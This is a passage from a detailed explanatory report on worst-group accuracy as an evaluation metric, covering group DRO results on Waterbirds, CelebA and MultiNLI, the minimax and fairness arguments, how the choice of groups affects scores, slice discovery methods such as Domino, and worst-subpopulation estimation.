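Between the original resolution and 56 pixels, the mean hardly changes, while the Asian rate rises by more than half and the Indian rate falls by more than a third. These changes may be due to chance. The smallest nonzero rate the test can measure is one false match in 3,000, so the Asian rate reflects roughly 8 false matches at the original resolution and 13 at 56 pixels. The gap between the African and Caucasian groups is less likely to be chance, with about 22 false matches to 2 in the original photographs.

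Every rate falls at 28 pixels, but this probably isn't an improvement, because with a fixed threshold, loss of detail tends to make the model reject more pairs of every kind, including photographs of the same person. At 14 pixels and below, all the models in the study rejected more than 90% of genuine matches.

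## Why report the worst group rather than another summary?

The main reason to report worst-group accuracy (WGA) is that developers often don't know how common each group will be once a model is in use. WGA is the lowest average accuracy that any mix of the named groups can produce.

### The worst mix contains only one group

Let L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ be the model's average loss on each of m groups, and let q₁, q₂, …, qₘ be the groups' unknown future shares, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The average loss in use is:

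average loss = q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + qₘLₘ

Call the largest group loss L*. Replacing every group's loss with L* cannot lower the sum, so:

average loss ≤ q₁L* + q₂L* + … + qₘL* = L*

For any mix of the groups, the average loss is at most L*, the loss on the worst group, and it equals L* when the worst group makes up all of the data. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the average loss is the error rate, so the lowest accuracy over all mixes is the worst-group accuracy (WGA).

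Sagawa and colleagues make the argument geometrically. With three groups, the possible mixes form a triangle, and each corner is a mix of one group only. The average loss is linear in the groups' shares, so it always reaches its maximum at a corner. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) uses the same fact to train models while protecting the privacy of their training data.

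In the road-sign example, this means that model B reads at least 85% of signs correctly under any mix of the four kinds of lighting, while A could fall to 40%, but only if every picture shows a night scene. If the testers know that night pictures will never exceed 10% of the total, the worst possible mix is 10% night and 90% dusk, which gives A 85% and B 91.3%. WGA can therefore be far too pessimistic when people know something about the future mix.

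The proof also assumes that the model's behaviour within each group stays the same. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models on changed data, includes this assumption in its definitions. Each group has a fixed distribution of examples, and only the weights on the groups change. If B's night pictures came from lit city streets and its users drive on unlit country roads, its accuracy at night could be well below 85%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tests this kind of change on Waterbirds by altering the mix of bird species inside the smallest group. Most of the existing methods it compares had a noticeably lower WGA afterwards, even though the group's definition stayed the same.

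### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the evidence about worst-group accuracy comes from Waterbirds and CelebA. Both have a strong spurious correlation and very few training examples that go against it. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, including 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) lists only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

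A program that used only the background would classify 95% of the training pictures correctly. On the test set, where half of each kind of bird appears on each background, its average accuracy would be 50% and its WGA would be 0%. Weighting the test groups by their training shares, as Sagawa and colleagues do, would raise its average to 95%.

CelebA has 162,770 training photographs, of which 1,387 show blond men. A program that always answered "not blond" would be right about 85% of the time, but its worst-group accuracy would be 0% because it would misclassify every blond man. Trained networks do better than this program, by an amount that depends on how they are trained.

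### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO, which trains a model to do well on its worst group, on both datasets and on MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions in MultiNLI often contain negation words such as "never", so the smallest of its six groups contains sentences that have a negation word but follow from the other sentence.

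Group DRO gives each group a weight. At each training step, it raises the weights of groups with high loss, then updates the model using those weights on the examples' losses. As on CelebA, this made little difference to worst-group accuracy once the network had fitted all of its training data. With the usual settings, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 65.7% for standard training and 66.4% for group DRO. Waterbirds was a partial exception, with 60.0% for standard training and 76.9% for group DRO.

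Group DRO worked much better with strong regularisation, either the penalty that helped on CelebA or early stopping. With the penalty, WGA on Waterbirds rose to 84.6%. The smallest group's accuracy was still 15.4 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C ÷ √n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. This gave small groups more weight in training. WGA rose again, to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

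The same regularisation made standard training worse. Its WGA on Waterbirds fell to 21.3% with the penalty and 6.7% with early stopping, so comparing the two methods at those settings would exaggerate the benefit of group DRO. A fairer comparison tunes each method separately:

| | WGA, standard training | WGA, group DRO | Average, standard training | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
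| CelebA | 47.8% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

These gains of 10 to 40 points, for which the paper is known, came with a drop of 1.4 to 3.5 points in average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues also tried a simpler method, drawing training examples from every group equally often. It came within six points of group DRO's WGA on the image datasets, but on MultiNLI its WGA was lower than that of standard training.

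### Scores since 2019

Recent scores on the two image datasets are only slightly higher. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, report WGAs of 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA. The highest published figures that *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists for methods with group labels are 93.5% and 92.0%, both from CPT, a 2024 method. The amount of labelling required has changed more. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, while ProME needs them only for a smaller validation set, which developers use to tune and choose between models.

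Progress is greater on CivilComments, where models classify online comments as toxic or not. The 16 groups combine that label with the identities a comment mentions. ProME's WGA there is 78.7%, compared with 69.0% for group DRO in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). ProME averages 87.0% over the three datasets, and the next best method with the same access to group labels averages 83.9%.

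Wang and colleagues warn that they took the other methods' scores from earlier publications, each with its own experimental set-up. This matters a lot, because published WGAs for group DRO alone vary widely. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, give one of the lowest for Waterbirds:

| Source of the group DRO score | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA |
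|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* | 90.6% | 89.3% |
| *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* | 86.5% | 88.3% |
| Park and colleagues | 78.6% | 89.0% |

The Waterbirds scores differ by almost 13 points, which is several times the apparent progress since 2019. So a lead of a point or two over a score copied from another paper is weak evidence that a method is better.

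Average accuracies are even harder to compare. Park and colleagues report an average of 84.1% for standard training on Waterbirds, while Sagawa and colleagues report 97.0%, probably because only Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) avoids this confusion by stating which weights it uses.

### A larger comparison

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, ran the comparison themselves. They trained over 10,000 models, using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each algorithm they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best and repeated it with three random seeds. They distinguish four kinds of subpopulation shift:

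- Spurious correlation, as in Waterbirds and CelebA.
- Attribute imbalance, where some values of an attribute are much rarer than others in training.
- Class imbalance, where some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- Attribute generalisation, where the test data include attribute values that never appear in training.

In the main experiments, the algorithms had no attribute labels for either training or validation. They consistently improved worst-group accuracy (WGA) over standard training only for spurious correlation and class imbalance. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with a rare class, the best algorithm raised WGA from 41.7% to 75.8%. On MIMIC-CXR, another set of chest X-rays, where the problem is attribute imbalance, the best algorithm raised it only from 68.6% to 68.7%.

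Yang and colleagues then looked for the part of the network responsible. They balanced the training data separately for the earlier layers, which learn features, and the final layer, which turns those features into an answer. Balancing the final layer raised WGA by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance, but not at all under attribute imbalance. This suggests that standard training often learns features good enough for the first two problems but combines them badly. Nothing they tried in this experiment helped with attribute values that were missing from training.

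Yang and colleagues' results on choosing a model are probably more useful to most developers. Training produces many versions of a model, and developers have to keep one. On six datasets, they compared several selection rules with an ideal rule that always picks the version with the best test worst-group accuracy (WGA). Choosing by overall accuracy lost 15.0 points of WGA on average, while choosing by worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any one label, lost 1.8. On CheXpert the losses were 30.9 and 0.4 points, respectively.

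Worst-class accuracy needs no attribute labels, so anyone with an ordinary labelled validation set can use it. It should help because, when groups combine a label with an attribute, a class's accuracy is an average over its groups, so WGA cannot be higher than worst-class accuracy. WGA can still be much lower, though, and the rule lost 5.0 points on CelebA.

### Precision can fall as WGA rises

Yang and colleagues also found a strong negative correlation between WGA and worst-case precision. A model's precision for a label is the share of its predictions of that label that are correct, and its worst-case precision is the lowest such share for any label.

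An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 20 of 1,000 men are blond. One model labels 10 men as blond and is right about 8 of them, so its accuracy on blond men is 40% and its precision is 80%. Another model correctly labels 18 of the 20 blond men but also labels 98 of the 980 others as blond. Its accuracy is 90% on both groups, so WGA has risen from 40% to 90%, but only 18 of the 116 men it labels as blond are blond, a precision of about 16%. If the label were a disease, most of the people flagged for treatment by the second model would be healthy.

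A model that was better at telling the two kinds of hair apart could improve on both measures, so Yang and colleagues seem to overstate this trade-off when they call it fundamental. But it is a good reason to report precision as well as WGA when false alarms are harmful.

The threshold at which a model predicts the positive class can also change worst-group accuracy (WGA) a great deal. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), a method that adjusts thresholds lowered WGA by 13.3 points on average. The drop was only 3.2 points when each group's score was the mean of its accuracies on positive and negative cases. Most of the apparent harm seems to have come from the choice of threshold.

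### Gains and losses in the other groups

WGA depends only on the worst group's accuracy, so it is the same whether the other groups' accuracy is perfect or only slightly better than the worst. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) addresses this by choosing, among the models with the lowest possible error on their worst group, those with the lowest error on their second-worst group, and so on. When reporting results, it is simpler to publish every group's accuracy. With dozens of groups, a reasonable compromise is to report the accuracy of the three worst, which *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) recommends because it is steadier than a single minimum.

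A more troubling problem is that WGA can improve while most users get a worse model. In the road-sign example, a model C that reads 60% of signs correctly in every kind of lighting would have a WGA 20 points higher than A's, although A is far better on 98% of the test pictures. If the other three groups keep their proportions to one another, C has the higher average only when night scenes make up more than about 65% of the pictures. Few buyers would choose C, and it would be a reasonable choice only for those who expected to drive mostly at night.

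Something similar can happen in training. When Sagawa and colleagues set the constant C in their group-size adjustment too high, accuracy rose for waterbirds on land but fell for landbirds on land, the largest group.

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to manage the trade-off. A developer sets a limit that no group's error may exceed and then minimises overall error, instead of making the worst group's error as low as possible. Repeating this with different limits shows how much each improvement for the worst group reduces overall accuracy. In some cases, a slightly looser limit allows a much lower overall error. For model C, this comparison would show that its extra 20 points at night come with a loss of more than 35 points of average accuracy.

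A low WGA can be a sign of a real problem that no change in training method will fix. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, trained models on hospital records to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions. Their largest database covered 212,140 patients. They grouped patients by age, sex, and race and ethnicity, and compared standard training with group DRO, balanced sampling, separate models for each group and selection by worst-case performance. With few exceptions, none of these did better than standard training, overall or for any group. When they trained for the worst age group, predictions of death became less accurate, particularly for younger patients. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping these groups may require more data or less noisy data.

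### Hard groups and neglected groups

A group may have the lowest accuracy because its examples are hard. Some night pictures may be so dark that nobody could read the signs, and a developer who worked only on those would waste effort that could have helped elsewhere. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes comparing regret instead of loss. A model's regret on a group is its loss on that group minus the lowest loss any available model achieves there.

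In one example, a model has to guess numbers from two groups. Every number in the first group is 0.1, and each number in the second is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model makes the same guess every time, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared distance from the true number.

| | Loss on constant group | Loss on random group | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
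| Guess 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the highest loss selects a guess of 0.6, while minimising the highest regret selects 0.3. Compared with 0.3, a guess of 0.6 lowers the loss by 0.03 on the random group, where even the ideal guess of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25, but raises it by 0.21 on the group that is easy to predict. The guess of 0.3 is therefore more sensible.

Regret can also mislead, as Agarwal and Zhang show with three models. The first has a loss of 0 on one group and 1 on the other. The second has losses of 0.5 and 0.9, and the third has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. Most people would choose the third. But its regret on the first group is slightly more than 0.5, while the second model's regret is 0.5 on both groups, so minimax regret selects the second. This happens because regret on the first group is measured against the first model's loss of 0, even though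 that model is useless on the other group. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) develops faster ways to train for the same goal, under the name minimax excess risk, but faster training doesn't remove a problem that comes from the goal itself.

Regret is hard to measure because nobody knows the best achievable accuracy on a group. Developers can estimate it by training a model on that group alone or by testing people, but the estimate will change as models improve. WGA needs no such estimate. It also describes what users experience, since a driver whose system misreads 60% of night signs is in the same danger whether or not a better system is possible. Regret is more useful for deciding where to work on improvements. If the best available model reads 86% of signs at night and 98% in daylight, B has one point to gain at night and four in daylight,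 even though night is its worst group.

### Very small groups

The group that determines WGA can be tiny. Only 1.2% of the Waterbirds training pictures show waterbirds on land. Whether such a group should decide the result depends on why someone is reporting WGA. If they report it because the future mix of groups is uncertain, a small group matters only as far as its share could grow. A known upper limit on that share justifies a less pessimistic figure, as with the 10% limit on night pictures. Some methods build in such a limit and search for the worst subpopulation above a given size without using named groups.

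WGA is also hard to measure precisely, because a few lucky or unlucky answers can change a small group's accuracy considerably. Waterbirds reduces this problem by including 642 waterbirds on land in its test set, instead of the 68 or so that the training proportions would give. *Stylized Meta-Album* shows that the expected WGA falls as the number of groups grows, even if the model is equally good on all of them, because at least one group is more likely to score low by chance. WGAs over different numbers of groups are therefore not directly comparable.

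The worst group is not always the smallest. In FMoW, one of the WILDS datasets, models use satellite images from five world regions to identify how people use land. Koh and colleagues describe a model that is 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Africa is generally the worst region, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), although Oceania has fewer training images. A tester who checked only the smallest group would have missed the problem in Africa. Because the worst group may not be the smallest, *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports accuracy on the smallest training group separately from worst-group accuracy.

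### Other ways to summarise groups

The most common alternatives give different impressions of the three road-sign models:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95.6% | 93.7% | 60% |
| Group-balanced accuracy | 80.8% | 91.3% | 60% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 40% | 85% | 60% |
| Average minus worst group | 55.6 points | 8.7 points | 0 points |

Group-balanced accuracy is the average accuracy on a mix in which every group is equally common. It uses information from all the groups and is less sensitive than WGA to one noisy result. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) reports it alongside WGA, and Yang and colleagues found that the two usually rise together. But it can hide a failure in one group. With four groups, a balanced accuracy of 85% could mean three groups at 100% and one at 40%. With more groups, the worst group's accuracy could be even lower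 for the same balanced accuracy.

A reported WGA can also be an average. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) computes WGA separately for each attribute, such as sex or age, and then averages the results. Good results on some attributes can therefore hide a very poor result on another.

The gap between groups measures inequality. *SegDebias* (2025) defines it as average accuracy minus WGA, while other researchers subtract the worst group's accuracy from the best group's. By either definition, model C has a perfect gap of zero, and a developer could close A's gap by making it worse in daylight, which would not raise its WGA. WGA also limits the gap. Because no group's accuracy can exceed 100%, the difference between any two groups is at most 1 minus WGA, as *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) points out. If WGA is 85%,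 for example, no two groups can differ by more than 15 points. A small gap, however, can occur at any level of accuracy.

WILDS uses different summaries for different datasets. It uses accuracy in the worst region for FMoW and WGA for CivilComments. When the test examples come from places absent from training, such as a new hospital, Koh and colleagues generally use the average. For Amazon product reviews, where the model predicts a star rating and each reviewer is a group, WILDS uses the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) gives the size of this test set as 100,050 reviews by 1,334 people, or 75 each on average. The minimum would depend on a single reviewer, perhaps one whose star ratings rarely match the text of their reviews. The 10th percentile is much steadier, but about 133 reviewers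 have accuracies at or below it, and the model could be wrong about nearly every review some of them wrote. That may be acceptable for star ratings but would be harder to accept if the groups were hospitals.

### The fairness argument

Fairness is another argument for WGA, besides uncertainty about the future mix. Someone who knew exactly how common each group would be might still think that a model should serve its worst-served group as well as possible, however small that group is. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) traces this idea to the philosopher John Rawls, whose max-min principle is to judge an arrangement by how well it treats the people who are worst off. In machine learning it is called minimax fairness, because the aim is to minimise the maximum group error.

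The usual alternative is to require equal error rates. Diana and colleagues object that this is often achieved by raising the error for groups that are easy to predict, without helping anyone else. They give the example of software that predicts which children are at risk of harm at home. Most of the families involved may be disadvantaged, so making predictions worse for some of them would hurt disadvantaged families rather than privileged ones.

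Minimax fairness, which makes the highest group error as low as possible, never gives any group a higher error than equal error rates would. Suppose a model has the same error rate, e, for every group. A minimax model's highest group error cannot be more than e, so every group does at least as well as under equal errors, and some may do better. The proof requires both models to come from the same set of candidates, and it will not persuade someone who values equality for its own sake.

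The fairness argument applies most naturally to groups of people. Accuracy on images of waterbirds on land matters for a different reason, which is that it reveals whether a model relies on backgrounds. The fairness argument also treats accuracy as a measure of benefit, which can be wrong when one kind of error does more harm than another. Diana and colleagues allow for this by measuring false positives or false negatives instead of overall error. A model that always predicts the negative class has a false positive rate of zero for every group, so minimising the worst group's rate alone would be pointless. They therefore limit that rate for every group and minimise overall error within the limit.

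## How should the groups be chosen?

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) covers only the groups that somebody has named. Testers can also get very different WGAs for the same model by dividing the data into groups differently.

### Merging and splitting groups

In the road-sign example, model A's WGA is 40%, its accuracy on night pictures. If the testers had put dusk and night together in one "low light" group, A's accuracy on that group would have been 80%, because it reads 720 of the 800 dusk pictures and 80 of the 200 night pictures correctly. If they had instead split the night pictures into 120 from lit streets and 80 from unlit roads, and A had read 72 of the first and 8 of the second correctly, its WGA would have been 10%, its accuracy on unlit roads.

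| Groups | Worst group | Model A's WGA |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures in one group | All pictures | 95.6% |
| Daylight, overcast, low light | Low light | 80% |
| Daylight, overcast, dusk, night | Night | 40% |
| Daylight, overcast, dusk, lit night, unlit night | Unlit night | 10% |

A's answers are the same in every row. The accuracy of a merged group is a weighted average of the accuracies of its parts, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Merging groups therefore never lowers WGA, and splitting them never raises it. If every picture were its own group, a single mistake would give a WGA of zero.

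A developer can improve a worst-group score without changing the model by merging the worst group into a larger one. A critic can lower the score by splitting the groups until some small group performs badly by chance. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the choice of groups needs its own justification.

### Labels combined with a suspected shortcut

The groups in Waterbirds and CelebA combine the label with an attribute that researchers suspect models use as a shortcut. Groups defined this way test whether a model relies on that attribute.

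The weakness is that somebody has to suspect the right shortcut. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) built a dataset with two shortcuts. Each example has a photograph that determines the label and, below it, a small red or green picture of a digit or an item of clothing. Both the kind of small picture and its colour are spuriously correlated with the label. Developers know the kind during training and model selection but learn the colour only at test time. Standard training produces a network that relies on both shortcuts, and making it robust to the known one does not make it robust to the other. Ghaznavi and colleagues report that methods using less group information did better against the two shortcuts together.

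WGA could miss such a failure. Suppose a model ignores the kind of small picture but is right on 95% of examples with the usual colour and 55% of the rest. If 90% of each named group has the usual colour, every group's accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 55 = 91%. The testers would report a WGA of 91% and see no sign that the model is right on only 55% of examples without the usual colour.

Even Waterbirds may have a second shortcut, body size, in addition to the background. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) found a cluster of landbirds that their network had misclassified as waterbirds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized. About 94% of the birds annotated as medium-sized were waterbirds. The network correctly classified roughly 80% of landbirds on water, so the background alone did not explain its errors.

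### Demographic groups

Age, sex and race are the usual choices when a model makes decisions about people. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a network to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. Its accuracy was 88% for men and 87% for women; by age, it was 91% for patients up to 60 and 84% for older patients. The results by race depend on which score is used. The table shows sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly clears).

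| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 87% | 43% | 94% |
| Asian patients | 86% | 48% | 93% |
| Black patients | 83% | 60% | 89% |

The model is least accurate for Black patients but has the lowest sensitivity for white patients. It catches more of the real cases among Black patients and also raises more false alarms among them. Testers therefore have to decide which error matters before they can say which group is worst.

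Comparing demographic groups can also suggest the wrong cause for a performance gap. Bissoto and colleagues note that performance differences between the sexes on chest X-rays often come from correlated factors, such as tubes and other support devices. A small gap between men and women also does not rule out large failures in other groups.

### Places, hospitals and devices

Models are often used in new hospitals, in new regions or with new cameras, so grouping data by where it came from matches a change that developers can expect. The direction of an X-ray is a good example because we know how it affects the image. The heart looks larger when the beam passes through the patient from front to back. One network's sensitivity was 46% on these images and 59% on images taken from back to front.

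A hospital's name is less informative, because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and habits all at once. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, give the example of a diagnostic model that depends heavily on one blood test. It could become unsafe in a hospital where doctors rarely order that test, even if the patients were the same. Developers could not tell from a low score at that hospital whether the patients or the ordering of tests was to blame. Grouping by existing hospitals also gives no score for a new hospital.

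### Intersections of several attributes

The worst group may be a combination of attributes, as in *Gender Shades*. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) examines a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The model's errors varied considerably between combinations of age and race.

Intersections are a problem because their number grows quickly as attributes are added. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and ten hospitals make 600 groups. A test set of 10,000 patients would average fewer than 17 per group, and many groups would be empty.

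When a group is defined by a combination of features, one feature can also account for most of the model's failures on it. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, gave the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 questions that it could answer by looking up codes in linked tables. It failed on 72.5% of the questions that required a long chain of lookups and asked for the code indirectly. It failed on 65% of all the questions with a long chain, so most of the difficulty came from the chain.

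### How Domino finds groups

Discovery methods search for groups that nobody has named. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a set of examples on which the model's average loss exceeds its overall average by a chosen margin. The examples should also be coherent, meaning they have something recognisable in common. The search uses validation data because a network may make very few errors on its training data.

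Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, proposed one of the best-known methods. It works in three steps:

1. **Represent.** A separate network, such as CLIP, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP learned from images paired with text, so images with similar content get similar embeddings, and so do phrases that describe them.
2. **Cluster.** An algorithm sorts the examples into clusters whose members have similar embeddings, similar true labels and similar predictions from the model under test.
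3. **Describe.** The method averages the embeddings in a cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding fits the result best.

The second step uses a mixture model. Let z be an example's embedding, y its true label and ŷ the model's prediction. The fit between the example and cluster j is:

fit = P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

P(j) is the cluster's share of the data, and the other terms are the probabilities of that embedding, label and prediction within the cluster. The algorithm starts with rough clusters, calculates how strongly each example belongs to each one, updates the clusters to match, and repeats. The setting γ controls how much the labels and predictions affect the clusters. At zero, the clusters depend only on what the images look like. They depend mostly on the label and prediction when γ is very high, so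 one cluster might hold all the false alarms regardless of what the images show.

At intermediate settings, a clustering algorithm can group together, for example, pictures of empty sky in which a bird detector wrongly detects a bird. The testers then measure the model's accuracy on each cluster, preferably using new data.

### Do the clusters match real failures?

Real data come with no list of the model's true weaknesses, as *HiBug2* (2025) points out, so researchers usually plant some and see whether a method finds them. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some of the planted groups were rare in training, some went against a spurious correlation, and others had many wrong labels. Their method, Domino, found 36% of the planted groups, while earlier methods found no more than 23%. On photographs, though, simply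 sorting examples by their true label and the model's prediction beat Domino's clustering at finding the groups that went against a spurious correlation.

The scoring was also lenient. It took the ten examples that belonged most strongly to a cluster and counted how many came from the planted group. Konforti and colleagues repeated this measurement on four datasets with known failures, but also checked the rest of the best-matching cluster. Domino's results on ordinary networks were:

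| Dataset | Ten most typical examples from the failing group | Whole cluster from the failing group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 53% | 5% |
| CelebA | 61% | 49% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 75% | 58% |
| MNIST-Sum (adding two digits) | 44% | 14% |

On Waterbirds, a person who looked at the ten most typical pictures in a cluster might guess the problem, but the cluster's overall accuracy would be almost no guide to accuracy on the failing group. Konforti and colleagues were testing their own competing method, which scored higher. It requires a network that first predicts named concepts, and it clusters only the network's mistakes, where failing groups are already concentrated. The number of clusters also matters, and developers who do not know the true groups have to choose it from indirect evidence.

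Results on medical images are more mixed. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) added two artificial marks to chest X-rays and made both correlate with the disease label. A simplified version of Domino, which did not use the true labels, recovered the groups created by the marks and the model's accuracy on each, but one of its clusters matched none of these groups. On skin photographs with no added marks, it found a cluster of 721 harmless and 17 malignant lesions on which the model was only 5% accurate.

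That last result, 5% accuracy on 738 lesions, is about 37 correct answers, so the model must have called at least 680 of the harmless lesions malignant. This is less surprising given that the method clusters partly by the model's predictions and malignant lesions are rare. The method probably grouped the model's false alarms together. Knowing that these errors exist is useful, but the cluster may not correspond to any particular kind of skin or lesion.

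The same problem affects the 2026 study of enlarged hearts. Bissoto and colleagues fitted 15 clusters on validation images and measured performance on separate test images, so the gaps they report carried over to new data from the same source. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded attributes. But the worst cluster consisted almost entirely of images the model had classified as positive, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%, so its accuracy is roughly the share of those classifications that were correct. It was also the only cluster whose AUC, which does not depend on the classification threshold, differed significantly from the rest.

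Some clusters did have a recognisable theme, most often the direction of the X-ray or the presence of a support device. One of the worst-performing clusters contained many patients with pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the network with group DRO to do better on that cluster, its balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Their pacemaker annotations covered only 200 test images, though, so the gain could easily be chance. The recorded attributes did not explain other clusters. Replacing CLIP with a version trained on biomedical data produced similar performance gaps but different groups, including four linked to lung disease where the original had none.

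Repantis and colleagues tested repeatability more strictly, using named yes-or-no properties instead of clusters. They looked for properties linked to a gap in error rates in one part of the data and checked them in another. To estimate the gaps chance would produce, they shuffled the yes-or-no answers among the examples and measured again. On LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents, 20 of 34 properties had a gap of at least 10 percentage points in the first part, but the procedure confirmed none of them. Only one exceeded the chance threshold, and its gap shrank from 36 points to 5 in the second part.

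The model may still have had systematic weaknesses on LongBench v2. The sample had only 115 questions, and in simulations of that size the procedure confirmed a real 10-point difference 1.5% of the time. The difference had to be about 46 points for the procedure to confirm it in 80% of simulations. On the table-lookup questions, where the effect was very large, the procedure did confirm that the model does worse on long chains. The LongBench result is a good reason to distrust gaps found by searching a small test set, whether a person or an algorithm did the searching.

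Discovery methods are therefore best at proposing groups. A tester can look at a cluster where the model performs poorly, work out what its members share, write a definition that does not mention the model's answers, and collect new examples that fit it. If the model also performs poorly on the new examples, the group belongs on the list for the next test.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

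Li and colleagues avoid naming groups altogether. Testers choose a minimum share, α, and a set of core attributes, Z, such as age, income or the length of a document. They then ask how badly the model does on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least α of the data and that differs from the rest only through Z. In symbols, a distribution Q counts as a subpopulation if the whole population P can be written as:

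P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, with a ≥ α

Here Q′ is everybody else. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Divide the evaluation data, which must be separate from the training data, into two parts.
2. On the first part, train a second model to predict the first model's loss from Z. The prediction, μ(Z), estimates the expected loss for people or examples with those attributes.
3. On the second part, rank the examples by μ(Z) and average it over the highest α share.
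4. Adjust that average for the second model's mistakes, using the difference between the actual and predicted losses in the selected share.

Suppose Z is age and the population divides into ten age bands with equal numbers of people and expected losses of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 12 and 19%. The average is 60 ÷ 10 = 6%. With α = 20%, the worst subpopulation consists of the two worst bands, and its loss is (12 + 19) ÷ 2 = 15.5%. These two bands can be far apart in age. For example, they could be the youngest and the oldest people, a group that few testers would think to name.

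| Minimum share α | Loss on worst subpopulation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 15.5% |
| 30% | 12.3% |
| 50% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 6% |

The second step keeps the result from being far too pessimistic. If these losses are error rates, a tester who picked the worst fifth of individual cases would include every error. Errors make up 6% of the data, so the error rate in that fifth would be 6 ÷ 20 = 30%. No real subpopulation need have a rate that high, because nobody can tell in advance which individuals the model will get wrong. Averaging within age bands keeps the tester from using this hindsight.

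Finance uses the same calculation, under the name conditional value-at-risk, to average the worst outcomes of an investment. It also has a formula that avoids searching through every possible subpopulation:

worst-case loss = the minimum over η of [η + (1 ÷ α) × average of max(μ(Z) − η, 0)]

For the age bands with α = 20%, setting η to 12% gives 12 + 5 × (0.1 × 7) = 15.5%, as before.

Testers can also choose the highest loss they would accept, then find how large the worst subpopulation must be to meet that limit. If the limit is 10%, the worst subpopulation must make up about 43% of the population. Li and colleagues call this share a certificate of robustness, and smaller is better. A certificate of 43% is poor because the loss could still be unacceptable for a third of the population.

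Choosing α still requires judgement. Li and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of a group that matters. To cover patients aged 50 or over of every race in the warfarin data, they set α to 5%, the share of the smallest such group. Smaller groups may still do much worse than the result. In the age example, the result is 15.5%, but one age band is at 19%.

The choice of Z matters at least as much. If the model fails in one hospital and Z contains only age, the method will average the model's errors there with its errors on patients of the same age elsewhere. Adding attributes to Z makes such failures visible but also makes the expected loss harder to estimate.

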